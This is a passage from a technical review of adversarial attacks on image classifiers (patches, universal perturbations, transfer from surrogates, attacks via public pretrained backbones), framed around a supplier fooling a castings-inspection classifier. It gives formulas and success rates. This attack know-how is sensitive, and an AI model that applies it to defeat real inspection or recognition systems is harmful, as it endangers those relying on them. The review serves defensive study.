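The background $I_{nt}$ replaces the photographs. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it works because the untargeted patch holds some vague information about the training data, since the patch makes the classifier put so many pictures into a few real categories. With a plain black background or random noise instead, the targeted patches were far less successful. This shows that the background matters, but it doesn't prove their explanation. It may instead be that the untargeted patch is just a strong distraction, and that a new patch that can override it can also override the contents of a real photograph.

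The main test used the label "toaster" and compared DiAP with a patch made from training images by the method of Brown and colleagues. When the attacker had the weights of a single target network, the patch made with images did better, although a DiAP patch covering 10% of the picture still succeeded about 80% of the time. When each method computed one patch on all five networks, the two performed about equally well. A photograph of a real toaster had to cover about half the picture before the networks classified it as a toaster 90% of the time.

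They then tried eight other labels, among them "banana", "jellyfish" and "minibus". When they computed a patch on the same model it attacked, patches covering 10% of the image succeeded between 47% and 79% of the time, depending on the label. At 20% of the image, the success rate exceeded 80% for every label. The choice of label therefore matters to an attacker, but these figures don't show whether "sound" would be an easy one.

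The result Zhou and colleagues stress most comes from tests on a target network that was not used to make the patch. When it covered 10% of the picture, the DiAP patch produced the chosen label on 44.95% of pictures, averaged over the eight labels. The patch made with training images averaged about 41%, and real photographs of the eight objects averaged 5.25%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that vague information about the training data may serve an attacker better than real examples when the target is unknown. A lead of less than four points over eight labels is weak evidence for that, but it does show that the lack of training images did not make the patch less effective, although all five networks had learned from the same dataset.

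Finally, Zhou and colleagues printed a "toaster" patch on an ordinary Canon printer, placed it in various scenes and photographed them with a phone from different distances and angles. Inception-V3 labelled the photographs in their paper as "toaster", but they give no success rate. They had computed this patch on all five networks, including Inception-V3, so the test shows that the patch still works after being printed and photographed, but not that it works on an unfamiliar classifier.

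The supplier would also have the practical problem of hiding the patch. A square patch that covers 10% of a photograph is nearly a third as wide as the photograph. A passer-by may ignore a colourful sticker of that size next to a banana, but anyone who looked at a casting would easily notice one.

### Photographs of something else

An attacker who wants real photographs can also use other people's. *Carpet-bombing patch* tested this directly by attacking one ImageNet network, ResNet-50, with patches computed on three different datasets. The patch maximises the following quantity:

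$$\sum_{l}\sum_{k}\big\|\big(f_l(x_\delta)_k - f_l(x)_k\big)\odot m_l\big\|_2$$

The program runs each photograph $x$ through the network twice, once unchanged and once with the patch pasted in ($x_\delta$), and measures how much each map of activations $f_l(\cdot)_k$ changes. The mask $m_l$ is zero where the patch sits and one everywhere else, so only changes outside the patch's area count. The formula uses no labels, so the photographs need not belong to any of the classifier's classes.

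ResNet-50 labelled 76.06% of 10,000 ImageNet test pictures correctly. A patch 50 pixels square, computed on other ImageNet pictures, cut this to 0.69%. A patch computed on Pascal VOC cut it to 0.26%, and one computed on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes filmed from a moving car, cut it to 0.48%. A patch made by the method of Brown and colleagues, which uses labels as well as images, cut it to 0.17%. The first three patches differed only in the photographs used to compute them, and street scenes worked as well as images like those the network had learned from.

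All three results are too close to zero to show whether matching images give a small advantage. A second experiment suggests that they sometimes do. The target was YoloV2, a program trained on Pascal VOC that finds objects within a picture rather than labelling the whole picture. Its score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 72.8 to 59.0 under a patch made with Pascal VOC images, to 63.1 with Cityscapes and to 64.3 with ImageNet. The patches made with unrelated images caused most of the drop that the matching patch did.

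These patches also faced easier conditions than the supplier's sticker, because they were never printed and stayed in the top left corner of every classification picture during both computation and testing. An attacker who can't control where his patch appears would need to add the random placements that Zhou and colleagues used.

Some algorithms work much less well with photographs unlike the training data. Mopuri and colleagues ran the original method for universal perturbations, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, on 10,000 photographs of places instead of ImageNet pictures. Its fooling rate on GoogLeNet was 28%, compared with 78.5% with ImageNet pictures. With noise instead of photographs, the rate was only 10.6%, hardly better than adding random noise to the pictures. The method works by pushing each sample image across the nearest boundary between two labels, and the boundaries near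 a photograph of a cathedral may not be the ones that matter for a photograph of a dog. Mopuri and colleagues' own pattern, made without using labels or photographs, reached 71%.

A developer who tested secrecy only against the older algorithm would have concluded that it worked very well. But the protection would have disappeared once an attacker changed methods, even if the attacker learned nothing more about the training data.

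### Weights that are only nearly right

The patch from *Carpet-bombing patch* depended far more on the weights than on the photographs. The ImageNet version cut ResNet-50's accuracy to below 1%, but it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, only from 70% to 63%. In another experiment, the researchers made a patch for the classifier Darknet-19, then fine-tuned the network into an object detector, saving a copy every 300 training steps. The patch's effect on the activations fell sharply within the first few copies. The researchers could still make a fresh patch for each copy, so the old patch had weakened because the weights had changed, not because the network had become harder to attack.

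Huan and colleagues tested an attacker in a similar position, who has the public network that the developer started from but neither the finished weights nor the private images. They argued that the scores of the public and finished networks move together, and based a simple method on this. The attacker runs the picture he wants to alter through the public network and looks at the scores before the network converts them to probabilities. He then changes the pixels in ten small steps, starting in a direction that pushes every score towards zero, the largest ones hardest. No pixel changes by more than 10. Each picture needs its own perturbation, so the attacker must have the picture itself and a way to alter the file.

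They fine-tuned four networks on each of three datasets: small photographs in ten categories, larger ones in 101 categories, and a private collection of documents and photographs from insurance claims about cosmetics. The attack changed between 22% and 30% of the labels, while the universal pattern of Mopuri and colleagues changed 17% to 24% on the same targets. The classifiers already mislabelled 8% to 15% of unaltered pictures, so the attacks caused real harm but left most labels unchanged. When the attacker started from the wrong public network, the average share of labels changed fell to 15%.

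All these rates are well below the 81% to 96% that Lee and colleagues reached with the target's own weights and no training images. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but those with patches suggest the same pattern. An attacker who has the weights of a convolutional classifier can attack it without its training images and be only slightly less successful. The castings company therefore cannot rely on keeping its photographs secret while the cameras on its production line contain the weights.

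## Attacks carried between models trained on different data

The castings company could keep the weights out of the supplier's reach by running the classifier on a server at head office and having its cameras only send pictures there. A discarded camera would then hold nothing useful. The supplier would have to compute his sticker on a surrogate model trained without the company's photographs, and keeping those photographs secret might start to hinder him.

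Zhou and colleagues computed patches on four networks without using any training images, tried them on a fifth, and got the label they wanted about 45% of the time. However, all five networks had been trained on ImageNet, so the attacker benefited from the target's training data even without the images. To have the same advantage, the supplier would need a network trained on the company's own 12,000 photographs.

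Lee and colleagues' transfer tests share this flaw, because they too carried patterns between networks trained on ImageNet. Huan and colleagues partly avoided it by using targets trained on images the attacker never saw, including a private collection of insurance photographs. But each target had started as a public network, and in the main tests the attacker used that same network as the surrogate. Those results therefore apply to an attacker who knows which public network the target started from, which an outsider may not know.

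### What a clean test would look like

Researchers could measure how much the company gains by hiding its photographs from an attacker who lacks the weights. They could train a target model on similar photographs, train several surrogates that each differ from the target in a known way, and run the same attack on the target from each surrogate.

| Surrogate | Training images | Architecture | Starting weights |
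|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Same as the target's | Same | Random |
| Other files | New images from the same source | Same | Random |
| Other source | Similar objects, photographed elsewhere | Same | Random |
| Other architecture | Same as the target's | Different | Random |
| Shared backbone | Similar objects, photographed elsewhere | Same | A public network |

For the last row, the researchers would also need a second target that started from the same public network. If attacks succeed less often from the "other files" surrogate than from the reference, the difference is the protection the company gains by hiding the image files. Any further drop with the "other source" surrogate is the protection it gains by hiding where the images came from. If the success rate rises again when the surrogate and target share a backbone, starting from a public network removes much of the protection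 the company gained by hiding its data.

The researchers would need to repeat each training run several times, because two networks trained on the same images from different random starts are not identical. They should train every surrogate on the same number of images. They should report each target's accuracy on unaltered pictures, because less accurate classifiers are often easier to fool, and measure how much random noise of the same strength as the attack reduces that accuracy. They should also try more than one attack, since a weak one can make secrecy look effective. None of the studies below does all of this, but several cover part of the table.

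### One dataset cut in two

The earliest evidence comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which trained networks on separate parts of one dataset. Some perturbations computed on one network also fooled a network trained on the other part. Attacks can therefore transfer between networks trained on different images, but this result does not show how much less effective they are than attacks between networks trained on the same images.

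Richards and colleagues measured this on four public datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 categories), and Mini-ImageNet (larger photographs in 100 categories). For each experiment they trained a surrogate and a target from random starting weights, so the two shared no public backbone. Each network learned half of the dataset's categories from half as many images as the full dataset offered. This let them vary how many categories the two networks shared and what proportion of the images within those categories they shared (none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all). They ran each combination five times and averaged the results, which meant training 250 networks for CIFAR-100 alone.

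The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in many small steps and keeps the total change within a limit. Success was the drop in the target's accuracy on test pictures from the shared categories. The table gives the correlation between that drop and each kind of overlap. A correlation of 1 means that success rises in a perfectly straight line as overlap increases, and −1 means that it falls in a perfectly straight line.

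| Dataset | Correlation with shared images | Correlation with shared categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On the two datasets with more categories, the attacker did better when his training data included more of the target's images, as expected if secrecy protects the target. On CIFAR-10, he did better with none of them than with all of them. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of picture at the same size, yet each kind of overlap helped the attacker on one and hurt him on the other. Richards and colleagues offer no theory for this difference.

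The two high correlations are also easy to overrate, because a correlation measures how regular a trend is, not how steep. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy by 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34 points as the share of images in common rises in equal steps from none to all. The correlation is 1, but hiding every image reduces the loss by only four points. On Mini-ImageNet, the researchers found that the attack lowered accuracy by 35 points when the models shared half the categories and three quarters of the images. This drop was larger than at any neighbouring setting, including those with greater overlap.

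The attacker also had several advantages that the castings supplier would lack. The surrogate and target always had the same architecture. Even when they shared no images, both training sets came from the same collection, which Suya and colleagues would count as complete overlap. The experiment therefore covers the "other files" row of the table but not the "other source" row. The perturbations were also very large. The limit was 0.3, which on the usual scale from 0 to 1 lets each pixel change by about 77 steps out of 255. Many other papers allow 10 steps. Random noise that strong can also reduce accuracy, so some of the measured success may not be due to transfer.

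### An attack that does not rely on the categories

Differences between the models' categories caused much of the irregularity. An attack on a surrogate tends to cause whichever error is easiest to produce, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another. If the target has only one category for dogs, it still labels the altered picture correctly and the attack fails. The supplier's attack could fail in the same way if the surrogate separates hairline cracks from wide ones but the company's classifier labels both "cracked".

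Richards and colleagues designed a masked attack to prevent this. At each step, the attack hides a random selection of the surrogate's categories and uses the rest to calculate a small change to the picture. It does this 100 times with different selections, then averages the changes. Averaging mostly removes changes that depend on a single category and keeps those that help regardless of which categories are hidden. With 250 steps, the attack needs 25,000 gradient calculations.

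On both CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the number of shared categories then made almost no difference, and attacks succeeded steadily more often as the models shared a larger proportion of their training images. An incomplete trial on the full ImageNet, with one run per setting, showed the same general trend. These results are the study's best evidence that keeping images secret hinders an attacker, because they separate the effect of the images from the confusion over categories.

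An attacker can also train two networks on separate images with few categories in common, use one to craft attacks on the other, and treat the success rate as roughly the worst he should expect. This estimate would probably be too optimistic for the castings supplier, because he would have to train both networks on his own photographs and so could not reproduce the difference between his phone and the company's cameras.

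### When hardening hurts

Developers can try to harden a classifier through adversarial training, which adds perturbed images with their correct labels to the training set. Richards and colleagues hardened both the surrogate and the target this way on Mini-ImageNet. Contrary to their expectations, the hardened targets were up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than ordinary ones. The harm grew as the two networks shared fewer categories, but it had almost no correlation (0.01) with the share of images they had in common.

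Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist perturbations from its own data and categories. An attacker whose surrogate was trained on other categories produces a kind of perturbation the developer never generated. A company that hides its categories may therefore be training its classifier against the wrong attacks.

Two other explanations are possible. The hardened networks were less accurate overall, and attacks lowered their accuracy less than that of ordinary networks, so part of the harm may come from hardening itself, which often reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The surrogate was also hardened along with the target, which may have made it more useful to the attacker. A test that hardened only the target would be closer to the castings company's situation.

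### Two search engines, three architectures

Alecci and colleagues came closer to testing data from a different source. For each of three tasks (telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women), they collected one set of photographs through Google and another through Bing. They removed duplicates, then checked the pictures by hand and discarded about 1,850 per set that showed the wrong thing, were drawings or were of poor quality. From each set they then picked 10,000, split evenly between the two categories.

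They fine-tuned three architectures, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, on each set at four levels of balance, which gave 72 networks. The most uneven version had 3,500 training pictures of one category and 875 of the other. Within each task, they ran seven computed attacks, using every network as a surrogate against every network as a target. They also tried six simple image filters, such as blurring, which brought the total to 12,960 tests. The attack success rate was the share of altered pictures that the target mislabelled, counting only pictures it had labelled correctly before they were altered.

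The architecture made the largest difference. Most attacks had little success when the surrogate and target had different architectures, whether or not the images came from the same search engine. The attacks worked much better when the architectures matched, even when one network was trained on Google's images and the other on Bing's. On the task of telling men from women, TI-FGSM, the only one of the seven attacks designed to transfer, fooled the target almost every time in four of the eight combinations of source, architecture and balance.

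The effect that Alecci and colleagues found for matching architectures could instead come from matching starting weights, so it is unclear whether the castings company should hide its architecture rather than its photographs. They describe their networks as fine-tuned, so each presumably began from weights that someone had already trained, but they do not name those weights. If they used the standard public ones, learned from ImageNet, then two ResNet-18s trained on pictures from different search engines began as the same network, while a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 began as different ones. Matching the architecture would then also have meant matching the starting weights. Richards and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from random weights, but they never varied the architecture.

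Alecci and colleagues compared attacks carried from Bing-trained networks to Google-trained ones with attacks in the opposite direction, using the most uneven training sets. They did not compare either with attacks between networks trained on images from the same source, so the results don't show how much protection a secret source gives. For cats and dogs, the spread of success rates was almost the same in both directions. For men and women, attacks on the Google-trained networks succeeded somewhat more often, but those networks were also less accurate to begin with. They conclude from a statistical test that the choice of dataset matters. Oddly, they report the significant result for cats and dogs, where they had described the two curves as nearly overlapping.

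Sorting ordinary web photographs into two classes is also a weak test of whether secrecy protects a classifier. The researchers removed duplicates within each set, but Google and Bing both index the public web, so the two sets may still have had pictures in common. Cat pictures found through the two search engines also look much alike. The castings company's pictures, taken by a fixed camera under industrial lights, probably differ more from the supplier's phone pictures than the two web sets differ from each other.

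Class balance matters more to the supplier. In the men-and-women task, when the target was trained on imbalanced data, TI-FGSM easily made the rarer class pass for the more common one, but the reverse was very hard. This held whatever the balance of the surrogate's training data. Cracked castings are rare and the supplier wants them to pass as sound, so he needs the easier of the two attacks. If the company trained on sound and cracked castings in the proportions its line produces, it may have made his task easier, and keeping those proportions secret would not prevent this.

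Simple filters also did surprisingly well. Alecci and colleagues made 336 comparisons per task, testing each filter against each computed attack in every combination of source, architecture and balance. The filter beat the computed attack in between 79 and 101 of them, mostly where the architectures differed. The strongest filter, at least for men and women, was a black square at a random spot near the middle of the picture. Making it requires no data or network, but it is also the easiest to notice.

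### Different pictures, same training data

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, published in January 2026 by researchers at the French company Thales, reports high success rates across datasets, but its test is easy to misread. The researchers attacked five programs that tell genuine faces from faked ones, using three attacks that could change each pixel by at most 9 out of 255. One of the attacks, FPBA, was designed for deepfake detectors. The table gives the percentage of attacked pictures that the target got wrong before any hardening.

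| Target | Pictures attacked | Projected gradient descent | Fast gradient sign method | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector as the surrogate | First dataset | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| Another detector | First dataset | 89.8 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
| Same detector as the surrogate | Second dataset | 65.1 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Another detector | Second dataset | 66.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |

The experiment does not support the researchers' conclusion that attackers can do serious damage without access to the defender's data distribution. Every detector, whether surrogate or target, had learned from the same collection of videos, FaceForensics++. The second dataset, Celeb-DF-v2, supplied only the pictures under attack.

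The figures suggest that the images caused the drop. In the third row, the surrogate and the target were the same trained detector, so no mismatch between networks could have weakened the attack, yet projected gradient descent fell from 99.6% to 65.1%. Switching to another detector weakened the attack by ten points on the first dataset but did not weaken it on the second.

The experiment's more useful finding concerns adversarial training. When the researchers trained detectors on pictures perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, the average success of the three attacks on the same type of detector fell from 85.7% to 31.5% on the first dataset but rose from 53.0% to 66.1% on the second. Richards and colleagues had changed the categories, while this study changed the source of the pictures. In both cases, adversarial training did harm outside the conditions in which the developer had applied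 it.

### Surrogates from another domain

In the studies so far, both networks learned the same kind of task from similar pictures. A supplier who could not photograph any castings would have to use a quite different network, such as a public one that recognises animals.

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) also has the shared-dataset flaw. Its researchers trained a generator, a network that produces perturbations, on paintings and cartoons, and the perturbations fooled networks trained on natural photographs. Although the attacker handled no ImageNet pictures, the surrogate used to score the generator's output had been trained on ImageNet, like the targets, according to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*.

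In one experiment in the 2019 work, the practice images and the surrogate's training data both came from a collection of chest X-rays, while the targets were trained on ImageNet. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe the result as better than random noise but only moderate. A network trained on X-rays is a poor guide to one that recognises animals and everyday objects, and someone who wants to protect unusual private images would hope for this kind of gap.

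Zhang, Li and colleagues then reversed the direction. Their attacker knows only ImageNet and public ImageNet networks, and attacks classifiers for seven other tasks. They also train a generator, which takes a picture $x_s$ and returns an altered version $x'_s$. In testing, no pixel may move by more than 10 on the scale of 255. During training, the program feeds both versions to the surrogate and compares the activations $f_s^L$ at a middle layer $L$:

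$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \cos\big(f_s^L(x'_s),\, f_s^L(x_s)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the generator's weights. The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common, so the generator is trained to make alterations that change the response of the surrogate's middle layer as much as possible. Zhang, Li and colleagues avoid the final scores because those are specific to ImageNet's categories, while middle layers tend to respond to more general features. Once trained, the generator can alter a picture of any subject in one pass.

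The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 classifiers under attacks that all used the same surrogate, a DenseNet-169 trained on ImageNet. Three of the tasks require fine distinctions between bird species, car models or aircraft types. The last row shows a version of the new attack that concentrates on the parts of the image that many of the surrogate's filters respond to together.

| Attack | Target trained on ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
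|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 87.4 | 94.4 | 92.2 |
| Projected gradient descent | 33.9 | 79.3 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| Generator from the 2019 work | 6.5 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 62.2 |
| New attack, concentrated version | 4.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

Projected gradient descent lowered the ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 41 points but the others' by only 7 to 9. The new attack, using the same surrogate, lowered accuracy about as much on the car and aircraft classifiers as on the ImageNet one. As with the universal perturbations described earlier, training on different data gave good protection against one attack method but little against another.

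The other four tasks used smaller pictures, and the attacks on them were much less effective. With a VGG-16 surrogate and a version of the attack that randomly varies the contrast and brightness of the practice pictures, accuracy fell from 94% to 53% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 21% on CIFAR-100. On STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, it fell only from 78% to 68%. On SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers, it fell from 96% to 88%, or to 82% with the best surrogate.

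The weak result on SVHN seems to fit the idea that unusual data protect a classifier, since house numbers look little like ImageNet's photographs. But the weak result on STL-10 does not fit, because STL-10 shows animals and vehicles, which are also common in ImageNet. Image size or the way the target models were trained may matter.

The starting weights may matter most, but the main text of *Beyond ImageNet Attack* does not give them for the bird, car and aircraft classifiers. Developers commonly start such classifiers from ImageNet weights because photographs of rare birds are scarce. If these three did, they and the surrogate had all learned from ImageNet, and the most striking figures in the table are evidence about shared backbones. If all seven targets started from random weights, the figures are strong evidence that an attacker does not need similar data. Zhang, Li and colleagues warn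 developers that a classifier is unsafe even when they reveal nothing about it, but if the targets in these tests started from ImageNet weights, their developers had in effect revealed a good deal.

### Why attacks transfer at all

An attack computed on a surrogate pushes the picture in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. It works on the target if the target's loss rises in roughly the same direction. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measure the agreement between the two directions by the gradient similarity:

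$$S = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\|_2\;\|\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)\|_2}$$

Here $\ell_F$ and $\ell_G$ are the losses of the surrogate and the target on picture $x$ with label $y$. $S$ is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

If the attacker moves the picture a short distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G\|_2\,S$, compared with $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G\|_2$ along the target's own gradient. So $S$ is roughly the share of a direct attack's effect that survives the transfer. If $S$ is 0.1, the surrogate's direction is nearly 40 times as effective as random noise, because in a picture made of 150,528 numbers, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.003 to the target's gradient.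 The attacker could make up some of the lost effect with a stronger perturbation.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues combine this with a second property, smoothness. A network is smooth if its gradient changes slowly as the picture changes. A smooth surrogate helps the attacker follow broad trends that the target is more likely to share, instead of small variations specific to the surrogate. They adapt an earlier theorem that uses both properties to give a lower bound on the chance of transfer.

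Their experiments suggest how a difference in training data might protect a target. They altered the surrogate's training data by blending pairs of pictures, pasting part of one picture into another, cutting holes in pictures, or making the labels less certain. Every alteration lowered the gradient similarity, and heavier ones generally lowered it more. Attacks from these surrogates also transferred less well. However, the alterations are artificial, and in the main experiments the targets were trained on the original version of the same dataset, so the castings company cannot tell from these results how much its own photographs would lower the gradient similarity.

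They also found that an attacker can compensate by giving the surrogate light adversarial training. This makes the surrogate less similar to the target but smoother, and on balance attacks transfer better. With heavier training, the loss of similarity outweighs the gain in smoothness. Richards and colleagues adversarially trained their surrogates as well as their targets, so this effect may account for part of the harm they attributed to adversarial training.

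Networks have similar gradients when they rely on the same features of a picture. Zhang, Li and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a car. They averaged the activations at a middle layer in each of two networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other trained to tell car models apart. Both averages highlighted the car in a similar way, although the networks had different architectures and tasks. One picture is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the success of the attack on middle layers.

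If this explanation is right, secrecy will protect the castings company's classifier better against attacks on some learned features than on others. Any network that separates cracked castings from sound ones must respond to thin dark lines on metal. If the supplier trains a surrogate on photographs of his own castings, it will probably learn to do so too, and an attack on that feature should transfer. The company's classifier may also have learned accidental clues. For example, if most of its cracked examples came from one plant with a darker conveyor belt, it may treat a dark background as evidence of a crack. The supplier's surrogate would not have learned this clue, so he could exploit it only by luck.

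An outsider with no castings is worse off, because he can target only edges and textures in general. The results for chest X-rays and house numbers suggest that such attacks can be weak. Secrecy should therefore help most when the images look unlike public ones, outsiders cannot photograph the same objects, and the developer started from random weights. Only the first condition clearly holds for the castings company. None of these studies used industrial images, so this remains a prediction.

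### How little of this concerns patches

Almost all the evidence in this section comes from perturbations that alter the whole picture, which are no use to the castings supplier. The patch studies described earlier tested transfer only between classifiers that were both trained on ImageNet.

Patches might transfer better than faint perturbations, for two reasons. An attacker can change the pixels inside a patch by any amount, so low gradient similarity matters less. A patch can also contain something that resembles the chosen category. A network that can recognise toasters may respond to a toaster-like sticker whichever photographs of toasters it was trained on. Such resemblance would be of limited use to the supplier, since "sound" means that a casting has no visible defect, and it is unclear what a sticker could show to resemble that.

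The patch in *Carpet-bombing patch*, however, lost most of its strength when it was moved from ResNet-50 to the closely related ResNet-18. If changing only the architecture can weaken a patch that much, changing the training data as well might leave it with very little effect. Zhou and colleagues' patches kept much more of their strength when the architecture changed, perhaps because the researchers computed each patch on four networks at once.

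The "other source" row of the clean test would be fairly easy to run with patches. A researcher could train networks from random weights on two separately photographed sets of the same objects, compute a patch on one network, and paste it into test pictures for the other. Repeating the test with a plain black square of the same size would help separate the effect of the patch's design from the effect of covering part of the object.

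## Secret fine-tuning data on top of a public pretrained model

Many of the transfer experiments were hard to interpret because the surrogate and the target may have started from the same public weights. Other researchers have studied that situation deliberately. It probably applies to the castings company, which would most likely fine-tune a public backbone. The supplier can download the same backbone, which gives him an early version of the classifier even if he never sees its finished weights or the company's training photographs.

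Developers have good reason to accept this risk. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to recognise 65 people from ten photographs of each. It reached 93% accuracy when they started from a public face-recognition network, but did little better than guessing when they trained the same architecture from random weights.

### How much of the public network survives

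The developer replaces the backbone's last layer, which outputs scores for the public categories, with a new layer for the company's own categories. The developer also decides how many of the copied layers to freeze, or keep at fixed weights during fine-tuning. Some developers freeze all the copied layers, some freeze only the earlier ones, and some freeze none.

Let $g$ be the public backbone without its last layer, $g'$ the same layers after fine-tuning, and $h$ the new last layer. The private classifier then computes $h(g'(x))$ for a picture $x$. The lists of numbers that $g$ and $g'$ produce are called features. An attacker who has only $g$ can look for a perturbation $\delta$ that moves the public features as far as possible:

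$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\big\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big\|_2\Big]$$

Here $D$ is any collection of pictures the attacker has, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel. The formula doesn't depend on $h$ or the company's photographs, so the attacker could finish the calculation before the company takes any photographs.

If the developer froze all the copied layers, $g'$ equals $g$, and the new layer receives exactly the distorted features that the attacker computed. If the developer let them change, write $r(x) = g'(x) - g(x)$ for the difference that fine-tuning made. Then

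$$g'(x+\delta)-g'(x) = \big[g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big] + \big[r(x+\delta)-r(x)\big]$$

Suppose the perturbation moves the public features by 10 units, and fine-tuning has moved the features of any picture by at most 2. The terms in $r$ can then cancel at most 4 of the 10 units, so the private features still move by at least 6. The private photographs protect the classifier only if they make $r$ large enough to cancel most of the movement or make $h$ insensitive to movement in that direction.

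Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how much fine-tuning changed the weights in three public networks and found that the earliest layers changed least. Their explanation is that early layers respond to edges and textures, which photographs of almost any subject share, so these layers need little adjustment for a developer's own pictures.

### Making one picture pass for another

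Wang and colleagues built a targeted attack on this weakness. The attacker takes a source picture $x_s$ and a picture $x_t$ from the category he wants. He then looks for an altered picture $x'_s$ whose activations at layer $K$ of the public network match those of $x_t$:

$$\min_{x'_s}\; \big\|T_K(x'_s)-T_K(x_t)\big\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x'_s,x_s)<P$$

$T_K$ gives the activations at layer $K$, and $d$ measures how different the two pictures look to a person. If the developer froze the first $K$ layers and the two pictures produce identical activations at layer $K$, every later layer receives the same input for both. The classifier must then give them the same label, whatever it learned from the private photographs.

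The experiment covered four tasks, with each classifier fine-tuned in whichever way made it most accurate. The attacker knew the backbone and which layers the developer had frozen. The attacker's pictures came from each task's test set, so they resembled the private training pictures but were not the same files. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, counting only pictures the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

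| Task | Public backbone | Frozen layers | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6 | 100 |
| Irises | VGG-16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7 | 95.4 |
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | None | 1.1 | 37.3 |

The attack became weaker as developers froze fewer layers, but the tasks and backbones also changed, so the table cannot show how much of the drop came from freezing. The traffic sign results support the idea that freezing fewer layers weakens the attack. The attack worked best there when it targeted layer 10, the last frozen layer, and less well when it targeted later layers, because fine-tuning had changed them.

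Testing only a standard attack might mislead a developer. When Wang and colleagues altered pictures so that the public networks would mislabel them, fewer than 0.3% of those pictures also fooled the private classifiers. The same public weights were far more useful when the attack targeted features instead of labels. *Headless Horseman* (2020) reports a similar finding for attacks that use only the feature extractor. One version, which needed no information about the target's categories, lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by over 40%.

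### An input built from a blank picture

An attacker may not even need a picture from the target category. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, attacked classifiers that recognised between 5 and 20 people. All were built on the public network VGG-Face, and in the main tests the developer had trained only a new last layer. The attacker knew the classifiers used VGG-Face but had no photographs of the people, list of their names or access to the finished weights.

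VGG-Face produces 4,096 features. The attacker starts with a blank picture and changes its pixels until one feature is very large and the others are zero. If feature $i$ has the value $a$, each category $c$ gets a score of about $W_{c,i}\,a$, where $W_{c,i}$ is the private last layer's weight on that feature for that category. The attacker doesn't know these weights, but one category usually has the largest weight, and increasing $a$ widens the gap between its score and the others.

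Suppose two people's weights for the feature are 0.05 and 0.04. If $a$ is 50, about the largest value that a normal photograph produced in these tests, the scores differ by 0.5 and the odds are only 1.6 to 1. If $a$ is 1,000, the value that Rezaei and Liu aimed for, the scores differ by 10 and the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so the classifier appears to have identified somebody with near certainty.

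When the classifier had five people to recognise, 88% of the artificial pictures made it name one of them with at least 99% confidence. With twenty people, the share was 79%. This is enough for an intruder who can open a door by being identified as any of those people. An attacker who wants a particular name has to try more pictures. Triggering all five names took about 48 attempts on average, and triggering all twenty took 413.

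The classifier was easier to trick into naming people who had more training photographs. That would help the castings supplier if the company's classifier had learned from many more sound castings than cracked ones. However, the attack replaces the whole photograph with an artificial picture, which the supplier can't do. These pictures are also easy to detect because they depend on feature values that ordinary photographs never produce. When Rezaei and Liu limited the largest feature value to 50, the attack almost never worked, though they warn that such a limit would also reject some genuine photographs.

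### One pattern for many private models

A supplier attacking with a sticker needs a universal perturbation, meaning one that works across many images, and it must still work after fine-tuning. Ban and Dong computed universal perturbations on three public pretrained networks, then tested them on classifiers fine-tuned from those networks for ten tasks, including recognising cars, pets and food. They appear to have fine-tuned every layer. The attacker knew the pretrained network and used the ImageNet images it was trained on, but no data from the ten tasks. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255.

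The method makes the first layer's activations as large as possible on both ImageNet pictures and random noise of varying brightness and contrast, so that the pattern does not become too specific to ImageNet. The table gives the average error rate on the ten tasks, in per cent, including mistakes the classifiers would have made without the pattern.

| Attack | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
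|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method | 43.9 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| *Fast Feature Fool*, one version | 48.6 | 43.9 | 77.7 |
| Ban and Dong's method | 72.2 | 77.8 | 95.3 |

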